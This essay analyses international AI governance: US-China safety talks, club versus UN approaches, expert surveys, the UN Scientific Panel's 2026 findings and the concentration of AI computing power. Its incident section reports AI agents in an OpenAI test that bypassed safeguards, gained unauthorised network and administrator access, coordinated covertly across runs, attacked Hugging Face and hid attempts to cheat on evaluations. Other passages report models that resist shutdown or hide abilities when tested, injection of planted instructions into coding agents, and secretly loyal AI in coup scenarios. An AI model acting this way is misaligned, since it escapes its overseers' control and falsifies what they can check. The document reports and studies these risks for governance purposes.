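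The channel is meant to give Washington a way to persuade Beijing that it had not ordered an attack if an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure. Whether it works will depend on details such as what counts as an incident and who answers at each end, questions an investor raises in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Two governments agreed at one summit on a channel of the kind the Advisory Body had wanted for every country. States had left this subject out of the Global Dialogue. The agreement is good evidence that small groups can act fast, but they can also exclude affected countries. OpenAI's agents had hacked an Australian government data portal, and Australia is not part of the channel.

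The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination on safety and for AI to stay under human control, and China promised more cooperation in its account of the meeting, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The most specific result came the next day, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

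If the understanding holds, it extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither government has described a way to verify it.

They also remain rivals. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. On his return, Trump described the United States and China as the only leading players in AI, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The measures in place so far fall well short of the inspections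 and training limits that Scher and colleagues want.

### Clubs that plan to let others in

Most serious proposals for a club would let more countries join over time. Amodei would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet the coalition's standards, which would include rejecting AI-powered repression. Members would gain access to chips, mutual defence and faster approval of new medicines. He wants it to become "less and less attractive to be outside", and hopes the whole world will eventually join.

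Scher and colleagues would offer newcomers security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would sanction states that refused. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* keeps more of the UN model. States would adopt a broad convention and add a protocol with institutions for standards, monitoring and settling disputes. A core group could adopt the protocol first, but it should eventually apply to every country.

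The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects several institutions to divide the work, some with universal membership and some limited to like-minded states. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* argues that states usually begin with narrow, practical measures and build wider institutions later, as they did in civil aviation and nuclear safety. For AI, it suggests a shared list of the worst risks, testing before deployment and incident reporting, any of which a country could adopt without joining a bloc.

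Pax Silica shows that a club can grow quickly when it offers commercial benefits. The United States launched the supply-chain initiative in December 2025, and it had 24 signatories after ten new partners joined in June 2026. The ten included Costa Rica, which had helped guide the UN negotiations on the Panel and the Dialogue, and El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the first Dialogue less than two weeks later. But membership involves cooperating on trade, not accepting limits on dangerous AI, so the initiative's growth is little evidence of whether states would join a club that restricts them.

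Latecomers must accept the founders' terms, as with WAICO, and a poor country that wants chips from Amodei's coalition would have little power to change them.

### Objections and the defenders' answers

Jordan Ryan (2026) responds to Amodei in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*. Ryan accepts Amodei's account of the risks but argues that a closed coalition would lack legitimacy, because people are more likely to follow rules they helped make. He adds that the coalition would have trouble with verification, which requires inspections wherever the risks are, including in countries the members distrust. Ryan wants the General Assembly to start a process on verifying frontier AI, with the most exposed states central to the work on testing standards.

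Defenders can answer that a ban that stops anyone from building a pathogen protects Lagos as well as London, whoever negotiated it. They can also point out that broad negotiations have been slow. Ryan himself recalls that the United States rejected a draft verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, after a decade of work. He concludes that governments should start designing inspections early. The episode also shows that one powerful state can stop a broad agreement. But such a state could also refuse to join a club, which would then cover much less of the danger.

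Critics also suspect the members' motives. Guerreschi (2023), in *Why a handful of nations shaping the global governance of AI*, compares the members to the five permanent members of the Security Council, which he says created the International Atomic Energy Agency only after all five had nuclear weapons. In fact, France and China had not yet tested one when the agency began work in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a better example, because it recognised those five as nuclear powers and required everyone else to go without nuclear weapons. But Ryan uses the same treaty as a model of broad participation. Almost every country has joined it, so a treaty can be nearly universal and still give its most powerful members special rights.

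Recent evidence supports the suspicion. On 12 June 2026, the day after Amodei published his plan for a coalition, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The order applied to foreign users in general, so even a friendly government could not assume that a club's leading member would keep sharing its technology.

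Defenders of clubs can reply that agreements last because they serve their parties' self-interest. Anton Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which halted a naval arms race only once Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need of more ships. This example gives the defenders limited support. The treaty had just five parties, but that small number had not been enough to produce an agreement earlier, and Japan withdrew in the 1930s when its interests changed.

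A club against China might also make the danger worse. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures look aggressive to the other and lead to an arms race. Amodei answers that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he supports talks with China alongside export controls. The objection does not apply to the club that Scher and colleagues propose, because China would be a founding member.

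The last complaint is that clubs overlook harm outside their member countries. Ryan notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, though many have weak cyber defences and hospitals that could not cope with a sudden epidemic. The same model could therefore do more damage there than in the country that built it. The G7's declaration on children shows that clubs can address everyday harms as well as catastrophes, but governments outside a club have no right to add a harm to its agenda.

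## How much weight should frontier risk get against development and representation?

Advocates of small clubs build their institutions around catastrophic risk. Inclusion-first supporters mostly accept that the danger is real, but disagree about how much of the UN's limited time and money should go to it rather than to computing power, training for regulators and a voice for excluded countries. UN bodies have given frontier risk more weight since 2024, while the governments of developing countries have shifted less in that direction.

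### Asking who is at risk

The Advisory Body called a complete and permanent list of AI risks "a fool's errand", because the technology and its uses change too fast. It proposed organising risks by vulnerability instead. A government that takes this approach asks who is at risk, where they live and who should be accountable, where an ordinary list would name a "risk to safety". For children, for example, the Advisory Body's consultations produced a package of measures that included impact assessments, strict data protection and content in languages other than English. A list organised by type of harm would split these measures between privacy, product safety and access.

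The United Nations report sorts its examples into harms to individuals, to politics and society, to the economy and to the environment. The economic examples include dependence on technology and the underuse of AI. A rural clinic that cannot get a useful diagnostic tool is therefore at risk, as is a patient misdiagnosed by a faulty one. On this view development is part of managing risk, though a government still has to divide its budget between development and other ways of managing risk.

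The approach suits frontier risk less well. The examples mention chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems under individual safety, and critical infrastructure under the economy, but none covers people losing control of an advanced AI system. That danger might threaten everyone, in which case asking who is at risk would not help a government set priorities. The question is still useful for planning defences, since an engineered epidemic would harm a country with few hospital beds more than a country with many.

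### What 348 experts feared in 2024

At the Advisory Body's request, the office of the UN technology envoy polled 348 experts from 68 countries between 13 and 25 May 2024. It asked how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months, and gave them 14 examples to rate from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned overall. The table gives some of the results, with separate averages for the 175 experts from the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, and the 173 from all other regions.

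| Harm | Concerned or very concerned | Average, Western group | Average, other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| States' use of AI in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from control and ownership of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and others | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Inaccurate AI information in critical fields | 58% | 3.53 | 3.88 |
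| Unintended autonomous actions by AI | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

These experts worried much more about false information and the concentration of wealth and power than about autonomous AI. But they rated malicious use almost as high as inequality, so they did not dismiss frontier risk as a whole. The malicious use category combines ordinary crime with terrorism, so the answers do not show how many respondents were thinking of mass killing.

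Experts from outside the Western group rated unintended autonomous action about a third of a point higher than Western experts did, which contradicts the idea that loss of control mainly worries rich countries. This was one of the two largest regional gaps in the poll, and the averages for Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America were all close to 3.3. The two groups' ratings of inequality differed by only 0.08. Both groups still placed autonomous action near the bottom of their lists. The poll therefore gives a reason to discuss frontier risk in a universal forum, but no sign that experts in the South wanted it to come first.

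The experts in Africa and in Latin America were most concerned about states' use of AI in armed conflict. Governments later excluded military AI from the remits of both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Admitting every country to a forum therefore doesn't ensure that it will cover the subject that most worries many of their experts.

Women rated all 14 harms higher than men did, and for ten of them the gender gap was wider than the gap between the Western group and everyone else. Giving states equal seats would not by itself ensure that delegations reflect this difference, because each government chooses its own delegation.

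The 18-month limit matters most for the low ranking of autonomous AI, because an expert who expected people to lose control of AI in 2035 could truthfully have answered "not concerned". The question also did not cover how many people each harm would affect or whether it would be reversible. The period ended in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack does not prove the experts wrong. The organisers recruited through their own networks and then sought out people from under-represented regions, so the sample was well balanced but not random.

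### Governments and other groups in the 2026 consultations

A rating scale lets people call everything serious, so a ranking gives a better idea of what they would put first. In the ranking that Tanner and colleagues report from the consultations before the first Global Dialogue, only governments chose capacity-building, while most other groups chose safety.

Governments may have chosen capacity-building for practical reasons, rather than because they think frontier risk is less serious. A minister in Lusaka cannot change how a company in California trains its models, but can use money and teachers as soon as they arrive. A universal body can also readily provide training and equipment, so it makes sense to ask one for them.

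The groups that chose safety may have meant different things by it. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, the first subject on the Dialogue's list, could cover both a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice and an agent that escapes its operator's control. The result therefore does not show that charities, companies and academics wanted the UN to focus on catastrophic risks.

### What the Scientific Panel found in July 2026

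The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Geneva Dialogue opened. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The text reflects a broad consensus among the 40 members, none of whom had to endorse every point.

Part of the problem is that AI capabilities are hard to measure. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Models score almost perfectly on a growing number of other tests, so those tests can no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Models may have memorised some of the answers during training. They may also recognise when someone is testing them, which would allow them to hide a dangerous ability.

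Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the data companies choose to share. Without standardised, independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, the Panel writes, confidence in AI safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". The Panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, but finds that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

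The most concrete evidence comes from cybersecurity. On CyberGym, a test that asks an AI agent to reproduce known flaws in real software, the highest success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. With help from advanced models, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers can use the same ability to find flaws before anyone repairs them. The agents themselves are vulnerable too. An attacker who plants instructions in the files that a popular coding agent reads can get it to carry out harmful commands, with a success rate as high as 84%.

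On loss of control, the Panel reports that models in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and that developers lack reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems. It warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" but does not estimate how likely this is. It also finds that AI is reducing the expertise private groups need to carry out chemical and biological attacks, though the extent of the risk remains unclear.

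Yoshua Bengio said more bluntly at the launch that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase (United Nations, 2026). This is an important admission from the people best placed to know, but it is compatible with either a very small risk or a large one.

The Panel also describes harm that AI already does. In 11 countries of the Global South, an estimated 1.2 million children have had their images manipulated into sexualised fakes. Chatbots that flatter users and agree with whatever they believe have contributed to severe mental health crises, some of which the Panel links to deaths. The evidence on jobs is mixed. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The Panel takes this as a sign that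 a country's institutions influence how AI affects its workers.

Much of the rest concerns development. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and this saved thousands from preventable blindness because an existing network of clinics could treat the people identified. Elsewhere, language is a frequent obstacle. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, translation software has mistranslated intravenous antibiotics as intravenous insecticides in information for patients about their treatment.

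Several findings connect safety with development. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English, and safeguards designed elsewhere may miss mobile-money scams in East Africa. The Panel considers developing countries disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because they have fewer ways to limit the damage. A regulator who can test a model in Swahili would therefore serve both aims. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

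The two aims conflict over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A hospital that uses one can keep its patients' data in the country, and no foreign supplier can withdraw access. But users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither monitor the model nor recall it. The Panel rates a developer's ability to prevent misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models, and much greater but still insufficient for closed ones. As open-weight models become more dangerous, governments that want both the widest access and the tightest control will have to compromise on one. The Panel does not say which, because its mandate forbids it to prescribe policy.

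Guterres was free to draw political conclusions. The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) records that he told governments "Do not wait" and promised proposals to help countries build capacity and share in AI's benefits. He has also called for common baselines for frontier systems and ways to verify them. If governments agreed, every leading developer would have to meet the same minimum requirements and let outsiders check compliance, but the new UN bodies have no power to bring this about.

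Guterres gives frontier risk and development roughly equal weight, and the Panel discusses both at length without ranking them. But in Geneva, the G77 took up the Panel's findings on concentration and not those on control.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics think any weight given to catastrophe is too much. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Critics add that such talk suits companies, because they have to do less about a disaster that may never happen than about a discriminatory product they already sell.

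Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and the United Kingdom, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

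The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms, such as bias. Participants remained much more concerned about those harms than about existential risk.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern. It is weaker evidence against the slower effect that critics fear, because participants read a few headlines, not years of news coverage. They also came from two rich, English-speaking countries. Above all, the experiments measured concern, whereas governments have to allocate limited money, staff and negotiating time.

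Britain offers a clear example of a public body setting aside one kind of harm to concentrate on another, which gives some support to critics of a focus on frontier risk. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on the most serious security risks and not on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers could, however, have assigned bias to a different body.

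Subjects compete for time at the UN Dialogue. Because states gave it a development purpose, frontier risk is more likely than development to be dropped.

Governments that dislike regulation may also try to leave both kinds of harm out of agreements, as the United States reportedly did with the Paris summit's statement. Civil society groups have responded by campaigning on both together. Their red lines of July 2026 cover mass surveillance and help with biological weapons. Addressing either harm requires regulators who can demand information from companies, so campaigners on each have a practical reason to cooperate.

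### How probability, severity and time change the ranking

Much of the disagreement depends on numbers that nobody knows. An example with invented figures shows how sensitive the ranking is to them. Suppose everyday failures and misuse of AI kill 10,000 people a year. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would kill 50 million, and that its probability is 0.001% a year for the first two years and 0.1% a year after that, because the systems become more capable. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths, an average over the possible outcomes.

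| Assumptions (illustration only) | Everyday harm, expected deaths | Catastrophe, expected deaths | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 15,000 | 750 | Everyday harm |
| Ten years | 100,000 | 401,000 | Catastrophe |
| Ten years, with a probability of 0.01% a year after year two | 100,000 | 41,000 | Everyday harm |
| Ten years, with 5 million deaths in a catastrophe | 100,000 | 40,100 | Everyday harm |

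Over 18 months, the period in the 2024 poll, everyday harm is 20 times larger than the catastrophe. Over ten years, under the same assumptions, the catastrophe is four times larger. Reducing either the catastrophe's later probability or its death toll by a factor of ten makes everyday harm larger again. Two experts could therefore share the same values and still disagree about which danger should come first.

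A government deciding how to spend money also needs to know how much of each harm a measure would prevent. If training for regulators prevented a tenth of the everyday deaths over ten years, it would save 10,000 lives. If an international agreement cut the risk of catastrophe by a hundredth, it would save about 4,000 lives on average. At equal cost, the training would be the better choice, even though the catastrophe is the larger danger. If the agreement instead cut the risk by a tenth, it would save about 40,000 lives on average and be the better choice.

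Averages also leave out things that matter to each camp. Inclusion-first supporters care about who dies, and whether those people had a say. Those who put frontier risk first emphasise that a society can learn from everyday failures but may never recover from a catastrophe.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, does not give a single ranking of risks. Its contributors, who include experts from Europe, Africa and Latin America, consider crime and misuse, damage to information and failures of critical systems the most pressing problems because these already cause considerable harm. They think catastrophic risk could have far-reaching consequences, but that nobody understands its triggers well enough.

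They then recommend quick containment for harm that is frequent and spreads fast. For harm that could be widespread and irreversible, they recommend tests before deployment, limits on capability that developers set in advance, and a way to shut the system down. This division makes sense for poorer countries, because most of the testing would fall to the companies and states that build the models. But the contributors also looked at how well 24 countries had prepared, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Even quick containment is difficult if a government does not hear about the problem.

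### Do the agent incidents of 2026 justify stronger powers?

In 2024 the Advisory Body declined to propose an international AI agency, but said states might need one if, for example, they faced the prospect of systems that people could not control or contain. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of that condition.

The Panel devoted its first thematic brief to the attack, which Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) summarises. During an OpenAI test, AI agents bypassed the safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access and administrator rights. They coordinated across separate runs through an internal software tool not designed for communication between agents. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some concealed their attempts to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations.

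Bengio said researchers had long warned that loss of control requires a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people want the system to do), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three "came together in a real system, not a laboratory". The Panel's experts concluded that the attack gives no assurance that people can reliably control agents as they become more capable and better at hiding their activity.

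Other evidence suggests that the agents were still within human control. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them. People could therefore trace the attack to a company and respond, though only after the damage was done. The Panel also found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and a company can correct such lapses without a new international body.

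The Advisory Body's condition requires only the prospect of an AI system that people cannot stop. The attack does not show that such a system exists, but it is a real case of agents evading safeguards and hiding their activity. Together with the Panel's judgement that nobody can guarantee control of more capable agents, that is enough to meet the condition. The Advisory Body's other conditions are further from being met. OpenAI could identify the agents as its own, which might be impossible if an unknown group ran an open-weight model. The attack also does not show that anyone has built AI far beyond human abilities.

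Meeting the condition would not oblige states to act, since the Advisory Body left the decision to them. It would strengthen the argument for particular powers, though the attack supports some of those powers more than others.

The best-supported measure is a duty to report serious incidents to a body open to every country. Governments elsewhere learned of this attack because a victim and a developer chose to disclose it. Smaller states have no part in the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, and a duty to report would give them warnings they cannot obtain themselves. The Panel's brief cites aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which already use incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. Panel member Qinghua Lu cautioned that these practices may not be enough as agents become more autonomous and harder to monitor.

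The case for international inspectors is less certain. An inspector might have noticed the neglected security practices before the test began, but so might a national regulator or an evaluator working inside the company. An international inspector would be independent of the developer's host government, which may want the developer to win a race. But states would have to agree on what inspectors could see, and developers would have to trust people from rival countries with their most valuable secrets.

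The Panel has the broadest membership of any body studying these questions, but it could not have compelled OpenAI to hand over its records. It published its brief ten weeks after the attack. States could discuss incident reporting at the second Dialogue in May 2027. To make reporting compulsory, they would need a treaty or matching national laws. The most important national law would be that of the United States, which voted against appointing the Panel.

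## Is the concentration of AI capability itself a catastrophic risk?

Many inclusion-first supporters object to concentrated AI as unfair, because a few countries and companies take most of the gains and write most of the rules. Some go further and argue that concentration could itself cause a catastrophe, even if AI systems always did what their owners wanted. Some AI safety researchers have reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point.

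The argument that concentration is a catastrophic risk has four premises. A small number of companies, mostly in two countries, control the chips, models, money and skilled people that the most capable AI requires. Economies, armies and public services will come to depend on that AI. Whoever controls something everyone depends on has power over everyone, unless voters, courts, workers or rival states can push back. Finally, AI may weaken those checks by reducing the need for people's work, which is part of the reason rulers and employers listen to them. If all this is true, a few people could do enormous and lasting harm, deliberately or by mistake, and nobody else could stop them.

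The argument depends mostly on the last premise. Vili Lehdonvirta, an Oxford professor who maps AI data centres, compares the countries that control computing power with oil producers, which have long had an outsized influence on international affairs. But dependence on oil has caused wars and recessions without giving any producer permanent control over its customers. AI differs from oil in that it might replace soldiers, civil servants or scientists.

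### How concentration could end in disaster

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Anyone who plans a coup today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and many attempts have failed because they refused. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace staff with AI that obeys only him. Someone could train a system to be secretly loyal to one person or group before an army adopts it. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to the systems that are best at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

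*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next AI system. They could start using it for their own ends before the public knew it existed, so rules that apply only when a product goes on sale would come too late. The plotters might also lose control of the system. One participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust AI with the takeover and could not easily use people to supervise it, which would give a misaligned system a chance to seize power itself.

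A failure in systems that everyone depends on could do great damage even if no one intended it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. If hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on the same few AI models, one flaw could affect them together. An owner could also cut customers off on purpose. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* compares computing power to the SWIFT payments network, whose operators can observe users and exclude them. However, engineers restored most of the computers hit by the CrowdStrike update within days, and a large supplier can often repair a fault faster than thousands of small ones. An outage would be catastrophic only if it lasted a long time or struck during another emergency.

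The AI race is dangerous because a few companies and governments can take risks on behalf of everyone. The UN Advisory Body wrote in its report that the concentration of decision-making in the AI industry "cannot be justified", and it wanted global rules partly to prevent arms races. Concentration explains why most of the world has no say, but the race itself comes from rivalry, and a single monopolist would have nobody to race against. Helping a third or fourth country compete at the frontier could therefore reduce concentration but make the race worse.

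Whole countries could also lose their bargaining power for good. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how countries or companies at the frontier might turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance, for example by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping international rules in their own favour. Faster growth could have the same effect. Suppose two economies follow the same growth path and one is a year ahead. If each doubles every eight years, the leader is 9% richer. If AI speeds up growth until they double every year, the leader is twice as rich, and if they double every six months, four times as rich.

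A country that is behind in AI still has some leverage. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* lists critical minerals, cheap energy, valuable local data and a large market, but warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers. The South Centre fears that developing countries will come to depend on foreign AI trained on their own national data, which would mean giving that data away before using it to bargain.

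A seizure of power or a lasting loss of bargaining power best fits the word "catastrophic" because it may be irreversible. Both also depend on the most uncertain forecasts, namely that AI will be able to replace most human work and that nobody will restrain leaders in time.

### The coalitions' political version

Two civil society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, published the clearest political statement of the argument in July 2026, just before the first Global Dialogue. The Forum describes itself as a coalition of 45 organisations from the Global South, and the Alliance has 26 members in Africa, Asia and Latin America (CADE, *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, 2026). CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation and Alliance member, published the full text.

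The coalitions write that AI has "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". Communities in the South supply minerals, land, energy, water and poorly paid labour for training AI models, but have no power to shape the industry or benefit from it. The coalitions conclude that the emerging order "lacks legitimacy". They also note that the leading companies' market value exceeds the combined national income of many Southern countries. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because it sets a company's total value against a country's income for one year.

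They made five demands:

- an end to "AI extractivism", with precaution as the rule for new technology
- "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate negotiations that gives every country duties but richer countries heavier ones
- a moratorium on selling and using AI that poses a high risk to human rights, and a binding UN treaty on transnational corporations
- rules on cross-border data that respect each country's right to develop, and communities' rights over data about them
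- a public computing facility, or "CERN for AI", with a central hub and a network of research centres for developing countries

The coalitions describe a disaster that has already begun and grows as dependence deepens; they do not predict a coup or human extinction. The Forum also addressed the safety debate in a submission to the United Nations in May 2026, which cited the International AI Safety Report as evidence of rapidly growing harm and declared that voluntary safety commitments "have failed". It asked for an independent mechanism with compulsory risk assessments before high-risk systems come into use and audits afterwards. It also complained that a "pro-industry approach" tends to dominate debates on safety.

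### The safety researchers' version

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without a coup, a rogue AI or any sudden leap in technology. In its account, economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because of deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%, so people do most of the work and buy most of what it produces.

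If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that do not. Wages will fall as a share of income, and people will have less influence as consumers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens, as with some oil-rich governments today. Companies can then use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the process harder to reverse. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but no longer decide much. A worse outcome is that they cannot compete with AI systems for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs.

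*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment could bring strikes, new laws or a collapse in demand for what AI companies sell, any of which might slow development. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that those who resist will lose out to competitors. Their argument is more convincing for a single company than for a large country that closes its market, and least convincing if several large countries act together.

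### Where the two versions meet and part

Like the coalitions, Kulveit and colleagues distrust voluntary promises and believe that formal rights are worth little to people without economic power. But the two groups disagree about the value of work that AI might replace. The coalitions see the labour that the South provides to AI companies mainly as exploitation, while Kulveit and colleagues think that people are also protected when others need their labour. A data labeller in Nairobi can at least organise a strike while an AI company needs her. If the company stops needing her, she may escape a badly paid job but also lose her bargaining power.

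The coalitions want to redistribute power from corporations and rich countries to the South. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want to prevent any small group from escaping control, including a government in the South that obtained powerful AI and used it against its own citizens. The coalitions' demand for sovereignty would not protect people from such a government, though their human rights demands might.

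Unlike both, Kulveit and colleagues warn that power may pass from people to AI systems, not only from many people to a few. This could happen even in a world with a hundred equal AI powers, because competition would push each to hand more decisions to AI. Their work therefore supports limits on how far societies rely on AI, but gives little support to the idea that spreading AI more evenly would make the world safe.

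### How concentrated AI capability is

The Scientific Panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of top-end computing power and China 15%, which matches the figures in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 machines. The study also found that companies' share had grown rapidly while the share held by governments and universities had shrunk. Epoch AI, a research organisation that published the same data, estimates that the sample covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. It cautions that customers in other countries may use these machines through the cloud.

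Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about 25%. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share higher, at around 11%, when measured by electrical power. That measure does not account for how much computing each chip does with its power.

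| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Location of AI supercomputer performance, 2025 (sample) | about 75% | 15% |
| Ownership of AI computing power, end of 2025 | over 70% for five companies alone | just over 5% |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Visits to websites of large language models, August 2025 | about 93% | about 6% |

Heffernan (2026) gives the investment figures in *United States vs China* and notes that Chinese government funds make the comparison difficult. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend around $670 billion on computing clusters this year, about 2% of the country's output. New construction is unlikely to close the gap between countries soon. Citing Epoch AI, the Indian news outlet ABP Live reports that the United States accounted for about 78% of the capacity added worldwide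 in the first half of 2026. India, the world's most populous country, has 1.6% of the total.

The companies that develop the leading models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five largest American developers used the equivalent of about 6 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025, roughly 30% of the world total implied by Google's share. A plotter inside one laboratory would therefore control much less computing power than the ownership figures suggest, and the owner of any rented chips could cut off access to them. But Epoch AI also finds that OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, faster than the industry as a whole.

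The gap between the United States and China is smaller in models than in chips. Heffernan reports that in March 2026 the best American model scored only 2.7% higher than the best Chinese one in a ranking based on users' preferences. The website visits in the table come from an analysis by the think tank RAND, which Lean (2026) cites in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*. They probably understate Chinese influence because they leave out companies that download Chinese models and run them on their own computers. Other countries remain far behind. Poleg calculates in *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power behind the recent notable models in Epoch AI's database.

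The evidence on talent is weaker. Nicolás Wolovick, a computer science professor in Córdoba, Argentina, told the New York Times that his best students regularly leave for the United States or Europe, where they can use better chips. His account is plausible but does not show how many people leave or return.

### Where the 90 per cent figure came from

The coalitions write that a handful of American and Chinese companies "control over 90% of global AI data center capacity". They give no source, but earlier publications suggest how the figure developed.

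The claim that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work appears to begin with the Oxford researchers Zoe Jay Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu. At the end of 2024, they searched the customer websites of nine cloud companies, three American, three Chinese and three European, for data centres that rent out AI chips. They found 87 American hubs, 39 Chinese and six European. The New York Times reported the claim in June 2025, citing these data and other research, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) repeated it in the same form.

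The wording had changed by January 2026, when *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), said that the United States and China "together control more than 90 per cent of global AI data-centre capacity". The paper later says that around 75% of the world's computing power is located in the United States and around 15% in China. Six months later, the coalitions used almost identical wording, but referred to companies instead of countries. In September, GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* gave the United States and China 90% of "global computing power".

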